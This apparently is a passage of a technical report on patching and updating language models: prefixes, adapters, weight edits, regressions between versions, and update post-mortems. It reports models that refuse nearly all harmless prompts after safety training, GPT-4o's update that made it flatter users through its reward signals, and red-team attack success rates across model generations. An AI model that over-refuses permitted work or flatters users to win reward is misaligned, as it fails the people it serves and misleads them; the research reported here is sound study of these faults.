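A vendor will eventually have a second fault to fix. Arif and colleagues tested adding a gender-bias fix to Llama-2-7B, starting from the toxicity patch, with which 43% of prompts still drew a toxic continuation. When they trained the same 50 rows further on gender bias, mixing in old toxicity examples as reminders, the toxic rate rose to 58%. When they froze the first prefix and trained a second one alongside it, the rate rose to 83%. Averaging two separately trained prefixes brought it to 100%, the same as with no patch.

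With a third patch, for harmful requests, the model refused at least 94% of those requests, but the toxic rate rose further, to 85% with one shared prefix and 93% with separate ones. The paper concludes that simply concatenating specialist prefixes produces a patch for several risks, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Its appendix does describe the forgetting as a fundamental limitation of current methods.

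### Adapters as hotfixes for code models

An adapter is still small, but it can do more than a prefix because it changes the calculations inside the model's layers. In software, a hotfix is an unplanned repair that quickly hides a serious fault, without much concern for elegance. Yang and Lo (2024) applied the idea to CodeGen, a family of programming models, in *Hotfixing Large Language Models for Code*. CodeGen was trained on public code that contained bugs, and it kept reproducing those bugs after the original programmers had fixed them.

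Each training example showed the buggy line, its repair and the unchanged code around them. The training loss rewarded the repair and penalised the buggy line. When the loss only penalised the buggy line, the model ended up producing neither the bugs nor the repairs. Another version added a KL term to keep the model close to its old behaviour on the unchanged code.

With a low-rank adapter, the 2-billion-parameter model's output matched a known bug 1,753 times instead of 3,393, and matched the repair 5,196 times instead of 2,555. Describing the correct code in a comment in the prompt helped much less, reducing bugs by 11% and raising repairs by 6%. Even those gains overstate the method's practical value, because a programmer would need to know the correct code to describe it.

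A second adapter taught CodeGen to write a placeholder instead of real email addresses it had memorised. For the smaller model, which has 350 million parameters, training the adapter on 640 examples took five minutes and cut leaked addresses by 99.3%. For the larger model, a hotfix adapter takes up 13.9 megabytes, while the model itself takes up 5.69 gigabytes.

Even with the KL term, both models solved a slightly smaller share of programming problems within 100 attempts after the bug hotfix. The share fell from 16.1% to 14.9% for the smaller model and from 32.9% to 31.1% for the larger one. Yang and Lo found no statistically significant difference, but with only 164 problems, a test could easily miss a real drop of a point or two, and both models' scores fell.

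Arif and colleagues compared adapters with their own prefix on the toxicity task. An adapter with 40 million numbers cut average toxicity by 73%, and the prefix, with 0.2 million, cut it by 69%. The adapter slowed the model's answers by 24%, and the prefix slowed them by 2.5%. A developer could avoid the adapter's delay by adding it permanently to the weights, since W + BA is a grid of the same size as W, but could then no longer simply switch it off.

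### Reducing harmful answers and needless refusals together

Safety patches commonly make a model refuse too much. A user who asks how to "kill a Python process", meaning stop a program, may get a lecture about violence. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SafePatching, which tries to correct both harmful answers and excessive refusals at once with two opposed patches.

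Both patches come from the same set of harmful questions and answers. The researchers train one copy of the model to make the harmful answers less likely and another to make them more likely, which weakens its tendency to refuse. Subtracting the original weights from each copy leaves two sets of changes, a safety patch and a permissiveness patch. Adding both in full would create conflicting changes to the same weights, so the researchers randomly drop part of each patch and use an importance score to find weights that are very important to the safety patch but not to the permissiveness patch. They keep the changes to those weights, scale them up to compensate for the dropped part, and add them to the original model.

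On Llama-2-7B-Chat, average attack success fell from 21% to 7.5% on harmful requests left out of training. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 8% to 3.3% on one test set and from 4.7% to 2.3% on another, as judged by a human annotator. Scores on general tasks stayed level. Most rival methods improved one measure at the expense of the other. SafeDecoding, for example, cut attack success to 1.5%, but the model then refused 81% of the harmless prompts in the first test set.

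Each half of the patch has an extreme effect when used alone. With only the permissiveness patch, the model refused no harmless prompts, but 86% of attacks succeeded. The balance between the two halves depends on two scaling constants that the researchers had to tune for each model. Arif and colleagues' refusal patch needs the same test on harmless prompts. After three rounds of training on different harms, a model trained with one of the rival methods gave no harmful answers but also refused 99.5% of harmless prompts, so a perfect safety score can mean that the model refuses almost everything.

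### Editing a single association

Weight editing has a narrower target, such as the link between a medicine's name and its maximum dose. A model's feed-forward layers process each token separately, and weight editing relies on the finding that the second grid of weights in such a layer, W, works roughly like a lookup table. W turns a list of numbers k (the key), which represents the subject, into another list v (the value), which encodes the model's stored information about that subject.

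The first step is to find the layer. In one common technique, causal tracing, researchers garble the question, then restore the model's internal state one piece at a time to see which piece brings the right answer back. Next they record the key at the last token of the medicine's name, and search for a value v that would make the model give the corrected dose. The last step is a calculation without further training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, give this form for a single edit:

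Δ = r kᵀ ( k kᵀ + C )⁻¹, where r = v − W k

Here r is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value W now gives, and C summarises the keys the model uses for everything else. Adding Δ to W moves the answer towards the new value while changing the other answers as little as possible.

In the simplest case, k has length 1 and C only stretches it, by a factor c. The edit then closes a fraction 1/(1 + c) of the gap. If the model's other knowledge hardly uses this direction, c might be 0.1, and the edit closes 91% of the gap. If c is 4, it closes only 20%, because a larger change would disturb too much else. The edit also shifts the value of any other key that overlaps with k. If a second medicine's key has an overlap of 0.3 with k, its value shifts 0.3 times as much, in the same direction. The model may then give a different dose for the second medicine, which nobody meant to edit.

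Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known methods of this type. ROME, from 2022, changes one fact at a time and requires W to give the new value exactly. MEMIT, from 2023, balances storing new facts against preserving old ones, spreads the changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts in a batch. After an edit, researchers usually check whether the model gives the new answer, whether it still does when the question is reworded, and whether nearby facts have stayed the same.

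### Thousands of edits in a row

Faults turn up over time, so a developer would have to edit the same model repeatedly. Liu and colleagues compared successive edits with batch editing on Llama-3-8B. After 2,000 successive edits, models edited with MEMIT and a newer method called AlphaEdit had lost many of the edits and much of their general language ability. With batch editing, the model still worked after 10,000 edits.

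So the problem depends on more than the number of edits. Liu and colleagues show that the worst-case change to the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits if the method doesn't account for earlier ones, and logarithmically if it does. With batch editing, the change stays bounded. They propose a formula that updates the model one edit at a time but produces the same weights as a single batch. It needs only a running summary of earlier edits, although rounding errors can build up over a long sequence.

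Other recent work also reports much longer sequences of edits. *HiEdit* (2026) finds that earlier methods decline sharply on most general tasks after 5,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, while its own method still performs well after 20,000. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reaches 20,000 by protecting the strongest directions in the weight grids, which it links to general ability. These are large improvements, but no single number of edits is safe for every model. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, accuracy had dropped sharply after 50 edits under every method.

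Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. They point out that the normal signal is extremely weak in some directions of the model's internal representations, so an edit that spills even slightly into one of them can be larger than the signal already there. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest direction is more than 100 million times stronger than the weakest. They don't assume that the weak directions carry anything important, so this argument explains fragility better than lost ability. More important in practice, their experiments found that editing the weights consistently damaged core abilities, and that a simple retrieval system, which looks up the new fact and puts it in the prompt, beat every weight-editing method they tried.

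With retrieval, the official dosing table for the fever medicine stays in a database, where a pharmacist can read and correct it. But the model must use the table rather than the information stored in its weights when the two conflict, and earlier edits can make it less reliable at doing so.

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 successive edits to Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on facts that none of the edits had touched. Each question came with a passage that agreed with the model's memory, correctly updated it, or contradicted it with a false claim. Anand measured how strongly the model preferred the passage's answer to its own, before and after editing.

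With gently trained adapters, the MMLU score was the same to four decimal places after all 1,000 edits, but the model's confidence had become a much worse guide to whether its decisions were correct. A risk score, calculated by ranking the decisions by confidence and adding up the errors along the ranking, rose by 0.107. Random noise of a similar size in the same layers raised it by only 0.005. In a full retrieval test, accuracy fell from 59% to 47% with the adapters and to 45% with MEMIT.

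That test was deliberately harsh, since it retrieved a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one for every question. The gentle adapters also made the model's text less predictable by one measure, so they did some general damage that MMLU didn't detect. But when Anand applied random noise heavy enough to cut the MMLU score from 63% to 37%, the noise harmed the model's judgement of evidence less than the edits had.

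Three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tried fell to guessing level on the MMLU exam after 1,000 edits, even though edit success stayed at 100% throughout. A developer who tested only the corrected facts would have missed the damage.

### Whether an edit survives later training

Developers keep training models after correcting them, and customers fine-tune them for their own work. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested how well edits survive in 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and later training. The edits usually decayed, but the amount varied widely.

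Fine-tuning can remove edits even when it isn't meant to. Fine-tuning Llama 2 with a low-rank adapter, as a customer might, cut AlphaEdit's success rate on 1,000 edits from 93% to 50%. The same kind of fine-tuning on GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, cut MEMIT's rate on 1,000 edits from 99% to 85%. Full fine-tuning barely affected those GPT-J edits, but on Llama 2 it removed most edits made by either method.

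When fine-tuning erases an edit, the old answer doesn't necessarily come back. In one example, the model originally said that a man had worked in Paris, an edit changed this to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model said London. If an edit that corrected a dose were erased, the developer would know to test for the old wrong number, but the model might give a different wrong number.

Studies disagree on whether leaving the edited layers unchanged during later training helps preserve the edits. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that it does. But when Cheng and colleagues made 100 edits to Llama 2, 98% still worked after they trained every layer, compared with 72% after they trained only the unedited layers. They suggest that training fewer layers forces larger changes in each, which indirectly disrupts the edits. The two studies used different editing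 methods, so each result may be right in its own setting. For now, it is safer to retest every edit after any further training, or to apply the edits again at the end.

### Choosing between a prefix, an adapter and a weight edit

The best choice depends on how much of the model's behaviour is wrong and on who runs the model. A prefix or adapter can change a general tendency, such as how readily the model refuses requests. A weight edit is better for correcting a single fact, at least while only a few facts need correcting.

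| | Learned prefix | Adapter | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to make | Under two processor-hours in the toxicity test | Minutes to a few hours on small models | A short calculation per fact, after a one-time survey of the model's keys |
| Size | About 0.2 million numbers | Millions of numbers | One grid, or several, changed in place |
| Reach | A general habit; weak at holding several corrections | A general habit or a set of related faults | One association, plus whatever overlaps with it |
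| Undoing it | Remove the prefix | Remove it, unless merged into the weights | Subtract the saved change or restore the old weights |
| Can a user leave it out? | Yes, on a local copy | Yes, on a local copy, unless merged | Only by keeping or finding the old weights |

Subtracting an edit gets harder after other edits or more training, because those later changes were made to the edited model. Restoring a saved copy is more reliable, but it discards all changes made since that copy was saved.

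The provider of a hosted model decides which of these patches to apply, and users can't leave any of them out. On a local copy, a prefix protects only if the user wants it, because removing it just means leaving out one file. That's fine for a hospital that wants correct doses, but a prefix is a poor way to stop someone who downloaded the model to write malware. Arif and colleagues count easy removal as an advantage, which it is for a vendor whose patch goes wrong.

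### From small models to frontier models

The largest model Arif and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues stopped at 8 billion because they lacked computing power, and Yang and Lo stopped at 2 billion. Most of the editing studies used models with 6 to 8 billion.

A prefix of 50 rows for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 16,384 numbers per embedding, would contain 819,200 numbers, or 0.0002% of the model. It is an open question whether it would control the model as well as prefixes control smaller ones. Arif and colleagues also calculate the download savings for a 70-billion-parameter model, but they didn't train a patch for one.

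The tested models' starting condition is a bigger obstacle to applying these results to frontier models than their size. The toxicity tests used models with little or no safety training, and the refusal tests used models that the researchers had made more compliant. A frontier model has already been through extensive post-training, so its remaining faults are the ones that training failed to remove. Cutting attack success from 70% to zero on a compliant model is weak evidence that the same method would remove a rare fault from a well-defended one. The tests also used short answers, while frontier models now work for hours on a single task, and nobody in these studies checked whether a prefix placed at the start still has much influence by the end.

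The damage found in small models may not carry over directly either. Cheng and colleagues suggest that larger models retain edits better, but GPT-J retained them better than the slightly larger Llama 2, so the evidence is thin. Anand's warning about testing does carry over: a model can pass every check on the edited facts and still have lost something important elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said that any of the corrections described so far was a learned prefix or a weight edit. Either company could make one cheaply but would still have to retest the whole model afterwards, which costs about as much for a patch of 200,000 numbers as for a much larger one.

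## Regressions: what an update breaks while the average improves

Developers who retest a patched model usually summarize the results as an average, such as the share of questions it answers correctly. That average can rise even if the model now fails some questions it used to get right. For example, after an update, a chatbot might improve on medical questions overall but give the wrong dose for a fever medicine when it used to give the right one.

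### Counting what an update loses

A regression is something that worked before an update and fails after it. On a test with right and wrong answers, researchers count negative flips, items the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

Suppose a developer tests two versions of a chatbot on the same 1,000 medical questions. The old version gets 800 right and the new one gets 840.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
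|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 100 | 100 |

The old version answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. The new version corrects 100 of the old version's errors but gets 60 questions wrong that the old version got right, so accuracy rises by four percentage points. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version gets wrong, or 60/800 = 7.5%.

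The developer can't calculate this rate from the two accuracy scores alone. The new version gets 160 questions wrong, and the old version could have answered any number of those correctly, from none to all. A rise in accuracy from 80% to 84% is therefore compatible with any negative flip rate from zero to 20%. To find the actual rate, the developer has to keep the old version's answers and compare them with the new version's one by one.

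A rollback also causes flips. If the developer restores the old version, users recover the 60 lost answers but lose the 100 gained ones, about 12% of what the new version got right.

Papers define the rate in two ways. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) uses the definition above. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an earlier paper on image classifiers, divides by all the items in the test, which gives 60/1,000 = 6%. The two rates can differ much more if the old version was poor. If it got only 100 questions right and the update broke 60 of them, the rate would be 60% by the first definition and still 6% by the second. The first is more useful to someone who already relies on the model, because it estimates how likely the update is to break a right answer.

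### Five upgrades on six tests

Sheng and Lu measured flips in five upgrades of small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, released between December 2023 and April 2025. They used two multiple-choice exams (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH) and two sets of programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP). The table shows the share of the old version's right answers that the new version got wrong.

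| Upgrade | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 | 29.3% | 41.5% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | 29.1% | 29.4% | 8.1% | 20.0% | 19.8% | 10.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 → v0.3 | 28.3% | 30.2% | 23.6% | 55.2% | 23.3% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2 → Qwen2.5 | 27.4% | 44.9% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2 | 24.7% | 47.2% | 4.9% | 17.7% | 25.4% | 12.9% |

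Accuracy rose in 29 of these 30 comparisons. The exception was Llama on MMLU-Pro, where it fell by 0.6 points. On the same exam, Qwen3 missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. It correctly answered about 430 that Qwen2.5 had missed, so its accuracy was only 2.1 points higher.

Some of the lost questions look easy. In one, a teacher gives five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, each with 15 students who each pay $15. Qwen2.5 correctly calculated a weekly income of $7,425. Qwen3 answered $2,925, which is the income from one weekday and Saturday.

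The highest rates probably overstate how much ability the models lost. The models had to answer the multiple-choice exams immediately, without writing out any reasoning, and Qwen2.5 got only 33% on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. Many of its right answers must have been lucky guesses, which can easily change after any update. Mistral v0.2 had solved only 449 of the MATH problems, and it may not have been able to solve many of those reliably either. By contrast, Qwen2.5 solved 1,196 problems on GSM8K, and Qwen3 failed only 31 of them.

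All five updates in the study replaced the whole model. A narrow patch may flip fewer answers, although a long series of weight edits can also seriously damage a model. The study is therefore better evidence that flips are common than of how many a particular patch will cause.

### Predicting which answers will flip

A developer who knew which answers were likely to flip could send those questions to a person or to the old version. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signals that can be calculated while the models run. The simplest is the new version's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its own answer. Others compare the two versions, for example by measuring the KL divergence between their next-token predictions, or how far the new version's internal state has moved from the old one's.

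Each signal's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed right. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

Confidence worked well on MMLU-Pro, scoring between 0.82 and 0.85 for all five upgrades. On HumanEval it scored only 0.42 for the Gemma upgrade, which is worse than chance. Adding a KL comparison raised that score by 0.34 but lowered the Mistral upgrade's score by 0.14. HumanEval is small, with only 17 flips for Gemma and 10 for Mistral, so these figures are rough. No method was consistently best on the larger tests either. Comparisons between versions often helped on MATH but added little on GSM8K, and combining several of them rarely beat the best single one.

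Sheng and Lu suggest that the form of the answer explains much of this. The model's confidence is informative on a multiple-choice question because the answer is a single choice, whereas a program can look fluent throughout and still fail because of one line.

On MMLU-Pro, the old version's low confidence in an answer partly predicted whether the answer would flip, with scores of 0.74 to 0.84. On HumanEval, the scores were between 0.44 and 0.64, so a developer couldn't find the fragile answers just by looking for questions on which the old version had low confidence.

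These scores also depend on knowing which of the old answers were right, which a company usually doesn't know for live requests. Without that information, the new version's confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.63 on MMLU-Pro. Low confidence also flags questions that both versions get wrong, which aren't regressions.

### The same upgrade with two different prompts

How much an upgrade breaks also depends on what users ask the model to do. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied models that grade a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. A regression here is a case where the old version gave the same grade as a human assessor and the new one doesn't.

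The study kept two prompts, UMBRELA and EXAM, fixed while changing the model. With UMBRELA, the model grades a passage using criteria in the prompt. EXAM lists questions that a relevant passage should answer. The model rates how well the passage answers each one, and those ratings determine the grade.

When Yu and colleagues upgraded Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, the regression rate was 4.8% with the UMBRELA prompt and 11.5% with the EXAM prompt, even though exact agreement with the human grades rose with both. They think EXAM is more fragile because a small change in one step can alter the final grade. But when they replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, the rate was 28.0% with UMBRELA and 11.5% with EXAM, so neither prompt is always safer.

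The paper describes the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct grades, which doesn't fit its other results. GPT-4o Mini agreed with the human grades 56% of the time on one dataset and 60% on the other, and GPT-5 Mini scored about 20 points lower on both. Losing 28% of the correct grades would lower agreement by only 16 or 17 points. The percentages must be shares of all grades, as in *Positive-Congruent Training*. By Sheng and Lu's definition, GPT-5 Mini lost about half of its predecessor's correct grades. The Gemini upgrade lost about 11% of its predecessor's correct grades with UMBRELA and between 22% and 26% with EXAM.

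Some of these flips may also be noise, since a hosted model can answer the same question differently on different days. Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini tests three times and found that average agreement barely changed. But a stable average can hide flips between runs of the same model, just as it can between different models. Comparing individual grades across the three runs would have been a better check.

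They also used Gemini 3.8 Flash to diagnose why newer Gemini models had failed. With EXAM, it attributed a third of regressions to treating slightly relevant passages as irrelevant, and 18% to a final score that contradicted the model's reasoning. The researchers checked 50 of the diagnoses by hand and found them reasonable. A developer might catch the contradictory scores with a simple automatic check, but a stricter standard for relevance is harder to spot.

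A company that has tuned its prompt for one version of a model should retest that prompt on the next version. The developer's tests can't replace this because they use other prompts.

Changing other parts of the system can cause regressions too. A chatbot that looks up doses in an official table depends on its search engine to find the table. Irankhah and Arif (2026), in *RAGFlip*, replaced an older keyword search with newer methods. One of them, E5, found a relevant passage among its top ten results for 2,959 of 3,452 questions, up from 1,600 with keyword search. It still missed 63 (3.9%) of the questions that keyword search had handled, and 28.6% when only the top result counted. A better search engine could therefore make the chatbot miss a table it used to find, even if the model stayed the same.

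### Safety behaviour across two generations

Safety can also get worse between versions. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to four models and later to four newer models from the same companies. Twenty-six professional red teamers wrote the prompts, which asked for help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half the prompts were text only, and the other half combined text with an image. Human annotators produced 82,256 ratings of the answers, on a scale from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful).

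The attack success rates below come from the paper's appendix.

| Older → newer model | All prompts | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 30% → 26% | 9% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 12% → 20% | 5% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 63% → 60% | 61% → 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 31% → 33% | 47% → 35% |

Attacks worked more often on the newer GPT and Claude models and less often on the newer Pixtral and Qwen models. The newer GPT model resisted text-only prompts slightly better but was much worse at resisting prompts that included an image, so a developer who tested only text would have concluded that safety had improved.

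The paper contradicts itself on some of these figures. It reports that GPT's success rate on text-only prompts fell by four points, which matches the appendix. But the main text gives GPT-4o's rate on those prompts as 4.3%, and going from 4.3% to 26% would be an increase of about 22 points. The main text also gives lower rates for Claude Sonnet 3.5 than the appendix does. The appendix is probably right, because the stated overall changes for all four families fit it, and a separate statistical analysis of the ratings also found that GPT-4o gave more harmful answers to text-only prompts than to prompts with images.

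The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often, according to Ford and colleagues. This might explain part of the increase, since a model that tries to give a safe, useful answer has more chances to say something harmful than one that refuses. But the evidence on refusals is inconsistent, because the main text reports that the Claude models refused most often, while estimates in the appendix show GPT-4o refusing far more often than Claude Sonnet 3.5.

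These are successor models, not patched versions of the same model, and the companies may have changed the training data, architecture and safeguards together. The study therefore can't show which change made two generations respond differently to the same prompts, or what a small safety patch would do. The number of annotators also fell from 17 in the first round to 12 in the second. A stricter second group would make newer models look worse, but it wouldn't easily explain why two families got worse and two improved.

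The paper compares overall attack success rates and doesn't count how many individual prompts changed outcome. The rate for Pixtral fell by seven points, but some prompts that failed against the old model may have worked against the new one, and an attacker needs only one that works.

Even a smaller version change can reverse most of a safety gain. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that robustness rose markedly from Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then mostly fell back at the point release.

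### Training the new version to keep old answers

One way to reduce regressions is to use the old version as a teacher. *MUSCLE* (2024), by Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, applies this to base models that companies fine-tune for a particular task. When the base model changes, the company has to train a new adapter, and the new combination may get questions wrong that the old one got right.

Echterhoff and colleagues start with the new adapter and train it further on examples of the task. At each token, they check whether the model currently predicts the correct next token. If it does, training pulls its probabilities towards those of the ordinary new version. If it doesn't, training pulls them towards those of the old version. The loss for one token is

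L = KL( new ‖ trained ) if the prediction is correct, and KL( old ‖ trained ) if it is wrong.

The old version thus influences training only where the model being trained makes a mistake. The old version will sometimes be wrong there too, but copying its mistakes can still have some value. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that users learn to work around a model's familiar errors, so a new wrong answer may be more disruptive than the old one.

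The method worked best when the old and new versions were about equally good. Between Llama 1 and Llama 2, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of all items flipped from right to wrong. Compatibility training cut this to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. Part of the reduction reflects the higher accuracy, because a model with fewer wrong answers has fewer chances to regress. But flips fell by about 41% and wrong answers by only 24%, so the training also seems to have specifically protected answers the old version got right.

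The results were worse when the new version had little to learn from the old one. Phi 1, a small Microsoft model, solved 3.4% of a set of mathematics problems, and its successor solved 30%. Training the successor for compatibility with Phi 1 cut its score to 27% and hardly reduced flips. In another upgrade, from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, flips on HellaSwag rose slightly.

Researchers continue to develop compatibility training for image classifiers. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) presents a method meant to preserve the gaps between a classifier's scores for old categories as it learns new ones. Such training can lower the expected number of flips, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular correct answer will stay correct. MUSCLE also needs access to the models' token probabilities and assumes that both versions divide text into the same tokens.

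### Sending risky questions back to the old version

A developer can also keep the old version running and send it the questions that the new one seems most likely to get wrong, though choosing those questions is difficult. Claude Fable 5 already passes blocked requests to an older model, so the basic routing mechanism exists.

In the example with 1,000 medical questions, suppose the developer sends 100 of them back at random. On average this recovers 6 of the 60 lost answers but gives up 10 of the 100 gained ones. The fallback improves accuracy only if it selects more losses than gains.

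Sheng and Lu sent 10% of questions back to the old version in three of their comparisons. For the Gemma upgrade on HumanEval, choosing the questions by a KL comparison recovered 5 of the 17 lost answers and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or three problems. For the Llama upgrade on MBPP, the best signal recovered 8 of 26 lost answers, but accuracy didn't change because the fallback lost as many correct answers as it recovered. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a comparison between versions recovered about a quarter of the lost answers, but accuracy fell by 0.3 points. The new version's confidence was a better signal there and caught 40% of the flips.

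Even these modest results somewhat overstate how well the signals would work in practice, because Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing how they performed. A developer would have to choose one in advance. Signals that compare versions also require running both models on each question, so every answer takes more compute.

The fallback guarantees only that a question sent back to the old version gets that version's answer, which may include a fault the update fixed. The developer can avoid this by excluding the patched topic from the fallback.

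Search engines allow a stronger guarantee because the system can keep both sets of results. Irankhah and Arif point out that giving the model the top ten passages from both the old and new search engines ensures that it loses no passage the old one supplied. The model may then have to read up to 20 passages instead of 10, and it could still use them badly. Merging the two lists into a single top ten keeps the reading shorter but weakens the guarantee. On one set of questions, merging cut the losses of BGE, a newer search method, from 97 questions to 23, but it also cut the net gain over keyword search from 1,177 questions to 873.

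### Limiting what a patch is allowed to change

Another approach restricts the patch itself. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, Zhang (2026) wanted a small visual question-answering model to recognise when none of the options is right. A chatbot might need a similar patch to say when a photo of a medicine label is too blurred to show the dose.

Zhang's method, ReFrain, does not change the model's weights. A small classifier uses the probabilities for the first token of the answer to score how answerable the question seems. The system replaces the answer with "none of the above" only if the score is below a cut-off. Zhang sets the cut-off using separate questions that the model already answers correctly, and can choose how many of those answers the patch may replace.

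The table shows the results for 5,626 ordinary questions and 5,052 unanswerable ones. "Repaired" means the model answered an ordinary question wrong before the patch and right afterwards.

| Patch | Unanswerable questions correctly declined | Right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, no losses allowed in calibration | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, up to 0.5% allowed | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
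| Same classifier, default cut-off | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |
| Retraining on examples of refusal | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |

The default cut-off catches far more unanswerable questions, but it also discards 298 good answers. The safety classifiers on Fable 5 involve much the same trade-off.

ReFrain is restricted so that it can change a right answer to "none of the above" but never to a different wrong answer. A parent might no longer get the correct dose, but the patch couldn't replace it with another number. The same restriction prevents the patch from correcting ordinary wrong answers, which retraining sometimes does. In a later test on new images, retraining corrected five wrong answers and lost four right ones, and the retrained model declined more of the unanswerable questions than either version of ReFrain.

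The setting with no allowed losses also has a weaker statistical guarantee. Zhang grouped the questions by image and calibrated the cut-off on 183 groups. If a new group comes from the same source, the chance that the patch loses any right answer in it is at most 1/184, or about 0.5%. Over 416 new groups, the expected number with a loss could be as high as 2.3, although Zhang's test found none. The guarantee doesn't cover users who ask different kinds of questions, and the setting that allows 0.5% losses has no such guarantee even for similar questions.

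### Proving a limit before the update

One approach calculates in advance how far the weights can move without harming a chosen ability. In *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues give each weight a permitted range and prove that the model keeps a minimum average score for every combination of weights within those ranges. The developer can then train the model in any way, as long as each weight ends up inside its range. The method moves any weight that falls outside its range to the nearest permitted value.

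A model with a single weight shows how the proof works. Suppose the model multiplies its input by the weight, which is 2 and may be changed to any value from 1.9 to 2.1. For an input of 3, the output must lie between 5.7 and 6.3. If the model answers "yes" whenever the output is above 5, no permitted update can change its answer for that input. The developer could repeat this calculation for many test inputs and widen the range until the guaranteed score would fall below the minimum.

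The limits get looser with each layer. Suppose the output then passes through a second weight, which can range from 0.9 to 1.1. The final output could be anywhere from 5.13 to 6.93, and after a few more layers the possible range would include values below 5. The proof would then fail even if no realistic update would change the answer. To keep the proof valid, the method has to narrow the permitted ranges, which can leave the early layers of a deep network almost frozen.

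The guarantee also has to allow for sampling error, because the developer tests a limited number of examples. With 1,000 independent examples and 95% confidence, a standard bound used in the paper requires a margin of about 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee 80% accuracy on similar questions in general, the developer would have to prove about 84% on the test set.

Even a valid proof doesn't rule out negative flips, because in these experiments it covers only the average. If the old version gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and the developer proves that accuracy will stay at or above 78%, an update could still get 220 of those 800 wrong if it corrected all 200 of the old version's errors. In principle, the framework could use a measure of whether individual predictions stay the same, which would address flips more directly.

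Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on small image classifiers and on tools that detect hate speech or judge whether a text is positive or negative. The text tools used numerical representations from large language models, but the researchers trained and certified only the final layer on top of them. They didn't certify an update to a model that writes its own answers, such as a chatbot that gives medicine doses.

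## Why tests before an update miss regressions

No lab can yet prove in advance that an update won't make a chatbot worse, so labs rely on tests of the new version to reveal any damage. Sometimes the tests miss the damage and users find it. Three post-mortems (public accounts of a failure and its causes) describe such cases. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) covers an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Anthropic later explained a series of faults in the servers behind Claude, and then a decline in Claude Code's quality, neither of which involved a change to the model's weights.

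| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Claude, August–September 2025 | Claude Code, March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Post-training, including a new reward | Routing, server settings and compiled code | Reasoning effort, handling of old reasoning, one line of the system prompt |
| Checks that raised no alarm | Test sets and a trial with some users | Internal quality checks | Code review, automated tests, weeks of internal testing |
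| Who noticed | Users, within days; some expert testers had doubts beforehand | Users, over several weeks | Users, over several weeks |
| First change to full repair | About five days | Just over five weeks | Nearly seven weeks |
| Main promises | Let behaviour problems block a launch; announce small updates | More sensitive tests, in more places | Test every prompt change; put more staff on the public version |

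### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

GPT-4o's post-training includes reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI sets the weight of each signal.

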